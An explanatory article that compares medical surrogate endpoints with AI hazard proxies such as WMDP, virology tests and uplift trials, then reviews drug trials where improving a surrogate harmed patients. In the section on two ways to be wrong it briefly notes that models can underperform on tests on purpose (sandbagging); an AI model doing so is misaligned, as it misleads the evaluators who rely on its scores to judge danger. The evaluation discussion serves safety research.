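# Surrogate Endpoint Validation in Medicine as a Model for AI Hazard Proxies

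## What are surrogate endpoints and AI hazard proxies?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, and a trial of a cancer drug may measure how long tumours stay under control instead of how long patients live. Doctors and regulators have used surrogate endpoints for decades. Some drugs that improved a surrogate turned out to be useless or harmful to patients, and medicine has developed rules for when to trust surrogates.

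Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They can't wait for the harm to happen to find out, so they test the model and infer the danger from its score. How much of medicine's approach applies to that inference depends on which parts of the two problems correspond, so this section defines the terms first.

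### The medical terms

Much of the American vocabulary comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In this glossary, an endpoint is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse statistically in a trial to answer a particular question. The definition normally specifies what the researchers assess, when and with what tool. A clinical endpoint, such as death or a heart attack, directly measures how patients feel, function or survive.

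A biomarker is a characteristic that indicates a normal bodily process, a disease process or a response to treatment, such as cholesterol or the size of a tumour on a scan. By definition, it does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it in place of a clinical endpoint because it is expected to predict the treatment's benefit or harm. For example, blood pressure can be an ordinary biomarker on a clinic chart and a surrogate endpoint in a trial. Using a biomarker this way requires evidence that it predicts the clinical outcome, and most biomarkers never have enough.

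A treatment effect is the difference a treatment causes in an outcome. If 12 of every 100 untreated patients have a stroke, compared with 8 of every 100 treated patients, and the groups differ only in treatment, the effect is four fewer strokes per 100 patients. A treatment has one effect on the surrogate and another on the clinical endpoint, and the central question is whether the first predicts the second.

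It is hard to ensure that only the treatment separates the two groups. People who choose a treatment may be sicker, richer or more careful about their health than people who don't, and any of these differences could explain a difference in outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody recorded, so a difference in outcomes too large for chance must come from the treatment. The method works just as well when the treatment is access to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 77 people with little laboratory experience access to AI models and the internet, and 76 others the internet alone. If the volunteers had chosen their own group, the keenest might all have chosen AI. With random assignment, the groups were well balanced in education and experience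 at the start. Four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core laboratory sequence, so the estimated treatment effect was slightly below zero and well within the range of chance.

A randomised trial gives a sound estimate of a drug's effect on blood pressure and, if the trial runs long enough, on strokes. But even within the trial, the link between lower blood pressure and fewer strokes is still a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned patients a blood pressure.

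### Why trials use surrogates

Researchers usually use surrogate endpoints to save time and money. According to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an explainer from the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, partly in running costs and partly in lost market exclusivity. Researchers also use surrogates when the clinical endpoint is rare or ethically difficult to observe.

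Using blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke can make a drug trial much smaller or shorter. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a stroke each year and a drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect ten strokes in the group without the drug and seven or eight in the group taking it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To see the effect clearly, they would need many more patients or many more years. However, they can measure blood pressure in every patient, and a drug can change it within weeks. The reading may not matter to the patient in itself, as EUPATI's patient factsheet *Surrogate endpoint* points out, but it is useful because blood pressure is a risk factor for heart attacks and strokes. The Institute for Progress gives blood pressure for stroke prevention as its example of a fully validated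 surrogate.

### What counts as a hazard proxy

A hazard proxy is a test result that people use to judge how far an AI system could contribute to serious harm. The proxy is meant to anticipate realised harm, which is injury, death or damage from an actual event. People use hazard proxies for some of the same reasons that they use surrogate endpoints in medicine, but AI testing adds another. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that measuring performance on a harmful task, such as developing a biological weapon, is unethical and dangerous, so researchers have to find safe tasks that resemble it.

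The easiest proxies to run are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced with 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The set now in use is smaller. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge in models, lists 3,668 questions, more than half of them on cybersecurity. Because a public test of weapons knowledge would help malicious people, Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and filtered out the most sensitive material. WMDP is therefore an indirect measure of hazard, both because its questions only approximate hazardous knowledge and because such knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs.

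Troubleshooting tests are somewhat closer to practice. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions, with images, about problems that arise in virology laboratory work. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites 43.8% for one frontier model, and the AI company Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Hong and colleagues observe that such question-and-answer tests do not measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get the expert answer out of the model and then use it over weeks of work.

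Agent tasks require the model to do something, usually with software tools and over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends that each task match one step on a pathway to harm, so that the results together give an estimate for the whole pathway, and that each task have a precisely specified human baseline. In cybersecurity, an agent task can come very close to the harmful act. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company tested its Astra model against a hardened browser, the model found unknown flaws and chained them into a working attack. An attacker would have done much the same to a real victim. No biology test that runs on a computer comes that close, because it leaves out the materials and the bench work.

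Uplift trials change the object of measurement from the model to the person using it. They randomly give some people access to AI and measure how much better those people do than people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}},$$

so that $U = 5$ means a fivefold improvement. If people alone score zero the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. What "performance" stands for matters a great deal here. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, on tasks that people do at a computer. That is still a test score, although an assisted person earned it. Hong and colleagues counted completed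 laboratory work, which is an intermediate outcome: a measured result closer to realised harm than any test score, though still some way short of it.

### What decisions rest on the scores

Companies set capability thresholds in advance and use test results to judge whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it acknowledges that this is hard to say with full confidence. It therefore filters the model's use in real time, controls who may bypass the filters, and protects the model against theft. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but still restricted access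 to some of its biology capabilities.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how quickly evaluation results can lead to action. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

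Each developer here uses more than one measure. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test alongside private tests, and lists construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, among the limits of the whole set. Anthropic intends to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening. It doubts that the results are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work biologically.

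### How the parts correspond

| Medicine | AI |
|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint (blood pressure) | Proxy score (accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test) |
| Clinical endpoint (stroke) | Realised harm (deaths in an attack) |
| Treatment (a blood-pressure drug) | Releasing a model, replacing one model with a stronger one, or adding a safeguard |

The first two rows are straightforward, but the last is harder. A treatment effect is always a comparison, and each of the three AI "treatments" involves a different comparison.

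The effect of releasing a model is measured by comparing people who have it with the same people using the tools they already had. A score alone does not show an effect without a comparison, which is why developers report virology scores next to those of human experts. Validating the proxy for this purpose would require showing that models with higher scores add more danger relative to having no model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly emphasizes that a capability test should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harm.

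To judge the risk of replacing one model with a stronger one, evaluators need to compare the models' scores and have evidence that differences in scores predict differences in harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Because the sample was small and contained a large outlier, Beam's developers concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison is relevant to whether Beam adds risk when Kimi K3 is already available, but it cannot by itself show how much either model helps novices beyond what a search engine provides.

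A safeguard leaves the model in place but changes what people can get out of it. Li and colleagues offered one such safeguard with their WMDP test, a training method that lowers a model's score by making it "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Even if WMDP scores tracked real danger perfectly across fifty ordinary models, lowering one model's score this way would not necessarily make it safer, because the training might suppress answers to this sort of question and leave much of the underlying ability intact. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise warns that a lower score after such treatment does not demonstrate that the capability has gone. A proxy that is valid for comparing models can therefore be invalid for judging safeguards. Medicine has the same problem in cancer trials, where the time before a tumour grows again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly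 in breast cancer, as the Institute for Progress notes.

### Two ways to be wrong

A hazard proxy gives false reassurance when it gives a low score to a dangerous model, and a false alarm when it gives a high score to a model that poses little danger. Li and colleagues built WMDP on the reasoning that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together into a working sequence of steps. If so, most of the test's errors should be false alarms. Hong and colleagues' trial is consistent with this, since models that did well on biology tests gave novices no clear advantage in completing the work.

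A low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, which is why Anthropic takes several of its scores from a version of the model without the usual refusals. Models can also underperform on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and any test covers only some routes to harm. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and want uplift trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. False alarms also do harm, because restrictions on a capable model affect legitimate users too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards at launch to interfere with some defensive security work.

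The usual error with surrogate endpoints in medicine is to approve a drug that improves the surrogate but does nothing for patients or harms them. Some drugs for irregular heartbeats, for example, suppressed the irregular beats but raised the death rate. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then revoked the approval after confirmatory studies found no effect on survival.

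Reading too much into a drug's surrogate can let a harmful drug through, because a large change in the surrogate is a reason for approval. A high hazard score is a reason for restraint, so someone who reads too much into it will be too careful about releasing a model. False reassurance about a model more often comes from a test that found nothing, much like a small drug trial in which no side effects happened to appear. The medical error is closely matched when a developer releases a model because its safeguards score better, but the danger has not changed.

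### Who has drawn the comparison

The parallel between surrogate endpoints and AI hazard proxies has appeared in print several times, mostly in 2026 and mostly in passing. *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, an undated essay by Waters, mentions WMDP and surrogate endpoints one after the other as examples of indirect measurement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws the parallel more explicitly, taking from surrogate-endpoint theory the condition that a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Most of that paper, however, is about calculating how much evidence a clean test result provides. Vaccaro and colleagues use the word "surrogate" for a formula that would predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials reserved for spot checks.

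The more developed work applying surrogate endpoints to AI concerns usefulness rather than danger. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, treats each change to an AI product as a clinical trial and derives a rule for when test scores alone justify releasing it. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, examine a trial in which models working alone identified medical conditions 95% of the time, while members of the public using them did so 34% of the time. They estimate that better test design could account for only about half of that gap. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) adapts the medical theory to experiments in which AI-generated answers replace human participants. It concludes that past data can expose a bad surrogate but cannot confirm a good one for a truly new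 treatment, which is a problem for anyone testing a new kind of system.

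## Which drugs improved a surrogate and harmed patients?

Drugs sometimes improve a surrogate endpoint but harm patients, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The six trials below are among the best-documented examples. In each, doctors had sensible reasons to think that improving a measurement would help patients. The treatment improved the measurement, but patients who received it, or received more of it, suffered more harm than the others.

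This can happen in several ways. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease that is not on the causal path, so changing it does nothing for the patient. The treatment may do harm by another path, which the surrogate does not measure. Or doctors may push the surrogate beyond the range in which changing it had helped.

### Encainide and flecainide after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack later have premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Follow-up studies before 1987 had shown that survivors with more of these beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Sudden deaths after a heart attack often come from a lethal rhythm in the same chambers, so it seemed reasonable to suppress the extra beats. Earlier trials had been too small to show whether this helped, according to Wiki Journal Club, a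 site that summarises clinical trials.

Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide without waiting for a larger trial. Both drugs block sodium channels in heart muscle and suppressed abnormal heartbeats well, and the FDA had approved them for certain rhythm disorders. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

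The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987, aiming for 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and a portable recorder had detected at least six premature heartbeats an hour. Most had mild symptoms or none from these beats.

Before assigning anyone at random, doctors tried each patient on the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine) to find one that suppressed the beats. They succeeded in 75% of the first 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they received either an active drug or a placebo. Since treatment had already suppressed the beats in everyone in the drug group, that group should have had fewer deaths than the placebo group if suppressing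 the beats saved lives.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board found in the interim data that 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, as summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%) after an average of ten months. This is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac deaths numbered 17 and 5.

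The accepted explanation is that the drugs caused lethal heart rhythms. Maloney describes how a drug of this kind can turn harmless premature beats into a fatal fast rhythm, or make the heart more likely to fibrillate (quiver instead of pumping) when part of it is short of blood. The pattern of deaths is consistent with this explanation. Non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo, which suggests that the drugs made a new heart attack harder to survive. This is still an inference, and in 1991 the investigators still described the mechanism as unknown.

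Premature beats look more like a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death. The extra deaths alone don't prove this, because suppressing the beats might have saved some patients while the drugs killed more, and a trial measures only the net effect. Two other findings make that explanation unlikely. The investigators continued testing moricizine, which also suppressed the beats. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. In the long-term phase there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia with moricizine and 42 with placebo, so there was no sign of a benefit that the early harm could have hidden. Beta blockers do improve survival in patients like these, but Maloney notes that this appears to have nothing to do with suppressing premature beats.

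Cardiologists still disagree about which patients the result applies to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the result for people who have had a heart attack but objects that doctors have since applied it to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, and lowering LDL with statins prevents heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) is considered protective because people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL into LDL and similar particles, so blocking it should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol.

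Torcetrapib, developed by Pfizer, was the first CETP blocker to reach a large trial, and genetic, animal and early human evidence supported it. *Unravelling HDL*, a review, reports that people who inherit less active CETP have higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease, and that one such variant was found in a population of unusually long-lived Ashkenazi Jews. In rabbits, blocking CETP prevented the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review of the drug class, reports that HDL rose by 60 to 100% and LDL fell by up to 20% in early human studies.

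The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All first took the statin atorvastatin at whatever dose brought their LDL down to the target. The investigators then randomly assigned about half to add torcetrapib and half to continue atorvastatin alone, and planned to follow them for around four and a half years.

After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%, large improvements in the measurements doctors used to judge cardiovascular risk. But the investigators ended the trial on December 2, 2006, after a median of 550 days, because more of the patients on torcetrapib were dying. In the torcetrapib group 93 patients died, compared with 59 in the other group, a 58% higher risk. The risk of a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, was 25% higher. The absolute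 differences were small. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, a later study of blood samples from the trial, puts them at 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths.

The usual explanation for torcetrapib's harm is an off-target effect, meaning one not caused by blocking CETP. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, so at least that effect must have another cause.

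It is less clear that these changes caused the extra deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, and the extra deaths came from both cardiovascular and other causes. But the investigators also found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients whose potassium fell by more than the median, which would fit a hormonal mechanism. They looked for that pattern after the fact, though, and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

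*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review, argues that off-target effects cannot explain the failure at all. It calculates that the changes in HDL and LDL should have reduced deaths so much that an off-target effect would have had to more than double mortality to cancel the benefit. But three-quarters of that expected benefit comes from HDL. If raising HDL does nothing for patients, a much smaller toxic effect would be enough to explain the failure. The calculation is therefore better evidence against HDL as a surrogate than against toxicity as the cause of the deaths.

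Torcetrapib also showed no benefit on a surrogate closer to the disease than HDL, the thickness of the artery wall on ultrasound. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a separate trial of 900 patients in which the drug raised HDL by 52% but did not slow the thickening of the neck arteries over two years, and one secondary measure was slightly worse. The results came too late to serve as a warning, because researchers presented the imaging trials only after ILLUMINATE had stopped, as Rader recalls in an editorial published with the ILLUMINATE results.

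### What the later CETP drugs showed

Trials of other companies' CETP-blocking drugs help to separate the two explanations. Dalcetrapib did not have torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. It raised HDL by 30 to 40%, barely changed LDL, and made no difference to cardiovascular events in a trial of nearly 16,000 patients that ended in 2012. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by about 31%, but it made no difference to cardiovascular events either. Neither drug reproduced torcetrapib's excess of deaths, which suggests that blocking CETP is not dangerous in itself. The evacetrapib trial should also have shown a benefit if raising HDL protected people.

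Anacetrapib slightly reduced major coronary events. In a trial of more than 30,000 patients followed for about four years, 10.8% of those taking it had such an event, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo. The drug doubled HDL, but the benefit was about what one would expect from the accompanying fall in LDL and related particles. Evacetrapib is evidence against this explanation, because it also lowered LDL but didn't help patients. Defenders of the LDL explanation point out that the evacetrapib trial ran for only a little over two years, which may have been too short for lower LDL to make a difference.

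Researchers now present CETP inhibitors as a way to lower LDL. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports a talk in which the cardiologist Erin Michos recommended them for high-risk patients who cannot reach their LDL goals. In September 2026, the European Commission gave the newest of these drugs, obicetrapib, its first approval worldwide, for people with high cholesterol. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), had announced in July that the European regulator's scientific committee favoured approval based on the BROADWAY trial. The drug's effect on heart attacks and deaths is not yet known. The authorisation requires the company to supply the final results of an outcomes trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide*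 (2026). LDL has a far better record than HDL as a surrogate, but torcetrapib also lowered LDL and still harmed patients.

### Sodium fluoride and bone density

Many women's bones thin after menopause, and women with thin bones have more fractures. Most treatments in the 1980s only slowed bone loss, but sodium fluoride made the body build new bone. A four-year trial randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis and a previous vertebral fracture to fluoride or placebo, and gave all of them calcium. In the fluoride group, bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but fell by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone. The fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere, three times the placebo group's 24.

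The likely reason is that fluoride made poor bone. Lindsay (1990), in *Fluoride and Bone*, explains that fluoride enters the mineral crystals and alters their size and structure, and that the new bone can be disorganised, more like immature bone than adult bone. A density scan measures how much mineral is in the bone, but not how well the bone is put together. In untreated women, density and structure are linked closely enough for density to predict fractures, but fluoride raised density without improving structure.

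Part of the result is open to argument. Lindsay notes that most of the extra fractures outside the spine were incomplete, although complete fractures were also twice as common with fluoride. Kanis, Mallette and colleagues debated the trial's design in an exchange of letters, *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, and one letter suggested that the design had magnified the risks and minimised the benefits. A decade later, Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and found that fluoride did not reduce vertebral fractures and that higher doses led to more fractures outside the spine. The dose therefore probably explains some of the harm, but lowering it did not make bone density a reliable surrogate for this drug.

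### Venetoclax in multiple myeloma

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, as a surrogate for how long patients live. The BELLINI trial tested venetoclax in people whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had come back or resisted treatment. Investigators gave 291 patients two standard drugs plus either venetoclax or a placebo, in a two-to-one ratio (The ASCO Post, *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma*). Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. But an updated analysis in Oncology Practice Management's *Venetoclax vs placebo in combination with bortezomib dexamethasone* counted 12 deaths during treatment in the venetoclax group and 1 in the placebo group. Adjusted for group size, the death rate was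 about six times as high with venetoclax.

Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone*, attribute the extra deaths mostly to infections. Venetoclax did hold the cancer back for longer, as the surrogate, progression-free survival, indicated. That measure counts deaths as well as progression, so it included the fatal infections. But these were few compared with the patients whose cancer would otherwise have progressed, so the average improved even though more people died.

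Researchers have not settled whether venetoclax is a bad drug for myeloma or was given to the wrong patients. The updated analysis described the balance of benefit and risk as favourable in patients whose cancer cells carried a particular genetic rearrangement or made a lot of BCL2, the protein that venetoclax blocks. Those patients had the largest gains in progression-free survival, which is a reason to test the drug in them, but this argument still relies on the surrogate.

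### Blood sugar and haemoglobin targets

The remaining two trials tested whether to move a surrogate further when doctors already knew that moving it some of the way was worthwhile. In type 2 diabetes, the surrogate is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 review, recounts that an earlier British trial had shown that lowering HbA1c protects the small blood vessels, though the benefit for heart attacks and strokes was unclear. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk to intensive treatment aimed at an HbA1c below 6%, roughly that of a healthy person, or to a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9%. The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%. After three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard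 group. Slightly fewer patients in the intensive group had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death (352 against 371), but that difference could be due to chance.

Nobody has satisfactorily explained the excess deaths in ACCORD's intensive group. Dangerously low blood sugar, the first suspected cause, accounted for few of them, according to NEJM Journal Watch, although 16.2% of the intensive group had a severe episode compared with 5.1% of the standard group. NEJM Journal Watch also reports that the excess deaths occurred only among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed high, averaging above 7%, despite treatment. If low blood sugar levels were themselves deadly, the patients who reached them should have fared worst. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that a second large trial, ADVANCE, also brought its intensive group's HbA1c to 6.4% but saw no rise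 in deaths. However, its patients had started at 7.2%, compared with 8.1% in ACCORD, so they needed a smaller reduction.

Researchers even dispute whether intensive treatment was harmful. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a 2023 reanalysis of ACCORD, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and concludes that intensive treatment lowered mortality. This adjustment works only if the analysts measured everything that influenced both switching and death. The original comparison of randomized groups did not need that assumption, so its result is safer to rely on.

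The other trial, CHOIR, concerned anaemia in chronic kidney disease. Damaged kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cells, so haemoglobin, the protein in those cells that carries oxygen, falls. Epoetin alfa replaces the hormone. Earlier trials had shown that treating the anaemia improved patients' quality of life. The evidence that it also protected the heart came largely from observational studies and small trials, in which patients with haemoglobin above 12 grams per decilitre had fewer cardiovascular complications. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the results of randomly assigning 715 patients to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 grams per decilitre and 717 to a target of 11.3. Haemoglobin rose by 2.5 grams per decilitre in the first group and 1.2 in the second, but 125 patients in the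 higher-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. More patients died in the higher-target group, though that difference alone was not statistically significant. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

The safety board stopped the trial in May 2005, when it had less than a 5% chance of showing a benefit. In 2007 the FDA required its most prominent warning on the labels of epoetin and a similar drug. According to the FDA's *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESAs)*, aiming for haemoglobin above 12 had raised the risk of death and serious cardiovascular events.

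Singh and colleagues could not explain the harm, and they asked for more research on whether the haemoglobin level or the dose caused it. Patients in the higher-target group needed almost twice as much epoetin, but their haemoglobin still averaged only 12.6. A later analysis of the same patients found that those on the highest doses had, at every haemoglobin level, at least two and a half times the risk of those on low doses with mid-range haemoglobin. However, doctors give high doses to patients who respond poorly, and a poor response may itself be a sign of serious illness, so this comparison cannot show whether the dose caused the harm.

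### Sorting the failures

| Trial | Improved surrogate | Main way it failed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Fewer premature beats | Not on the causal path | How the drugs caused deaths, and which other heart patients are at risk |
| Fluoride trial | Denser bone | Not on the causal path | How much of the harm came from the dose |
| ILLUMINATE | Higher HDL, lower LDL | Harm by another path | Whether aldosterone or something else caused the deaths |
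| BELLINI | Longer progression-free survival | Harm by another path | Whether some patients benefit overall |
| ACCORD | Lower HbA1c | Pushed beyond the useful range | Why more patients died, and whether the treatment was to blame |
| CHOIR | Higher haemoglobin | Pushed beyond the useful range | Whether the level or the dose did the harm |

These categories overlap. A surrogate being off the causal path accounts for the lack of benefit but not for the harm, so the treatments in CAST and the fluoride trial must also have harmed patients in some other way. ILLUMINATE could go in either of the first two categories, since raising HDL was probably useless and the drug was probably toxic. Its place in the table reflects the LDL reduction, which should have helped patients.

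The "useful range", the idea that blood sugar or haemoglobin itself becomes dangerous past a certain level, is the least secure of the three ideas, and neither ACCORD nor CHOIR supports it very well. In both trials, the patients who did badly seem to have been those who responded poorly to treatment and whose doctors kept giving them more of it. If so, the harm came from the treatment used to move the surrogate, and ACCORD and CHOIR belong with ILLUMINATE and BELLINI as cases where treatment did harm by a path other than the surrogate.

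### How often surrogates fail

These six cases don't show how often surrogates fail. They are known because someone went on to measure clinical endpoints, and they are famous because the results were shocking. Surrogates that worked as expected attract less attention, as do treatments that improve a surrogate but have no effect on patients' health. Pelacarsen, whose results came out in November 2026, is an example of such a treatment. It lowered lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, by an average of 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that cardiovascular outcomes were no better. Where a drug reached patients on a surrogate alone and nobody ran the larger trial, we don't know whether the surrogate failed.

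Even a trial that measures deaths can miss this kind of harm if it is too small. About 1,500 patients were enough in CAST because the drugs more than doubled a high death rate. In ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib caused only four or five extra deaths per 1,000 people. At those death rates, a trial the size of CAST would have had about nine deaths in the torcetrapib group and six in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

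## Why can a surrogate that predicts outcomes still mislead?

Several of the surrogates in these trials, such as premature heartbeats and bone density, predicted how patients would fare. But doctors wrongly assumed that improving the surrogate with a drug would improve the outcome.

A surrogate can predict patients' outcomes well without predicting how a treatment will change those outcomes. Its individual-level association is how well a patient's surrogate value predicts that patient's outcome. Its trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint across many trials. Researchers who want to replace a clinical endpoint with a surrogate need a strong trial-level association.

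Many breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour, and some respond so well that no cancer is left when surgeons operate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, report that these patients went on to relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, the treatments' effects on this response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 25%. Critics objected that the trials mixed several types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments, and some argued that the individual-level association was enough to make the response a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject that argument. Flaws in the trial-level evidence are a reason to seek better trial-level evidence. The individual-level association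 can't replace it, because it doesn't show whether a treatment that increases response also reduces relapse and death.

### Where the surrogate sits among the causes

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) sorts the failures by where the surrogate sits among the causes of the outcome. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints the paper's diagrams, which show four causal structures.

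In the simplest case, the surrogate is not part of the process by which the disease harms patients, which is probably true of premature heartbeats. Buyse and colleagues explain that a patient with milder disease tends to have both a better surrogate and a longer life, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. Researchers can adjust for the risk factors they have measured, but not for those they don't know about.

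In another structure, the disease causes harm through several pathways, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate. Patients benefit, but less than the surrogate predicts, because the other pathways still cause harm.

A useful drug may also look useless because it works through a pathway that doesn't involve the surrogate, or because the surrogate is insensitive to the drug's effect. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) note in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that people generally worry less about this error than about accepting a harmful drug.

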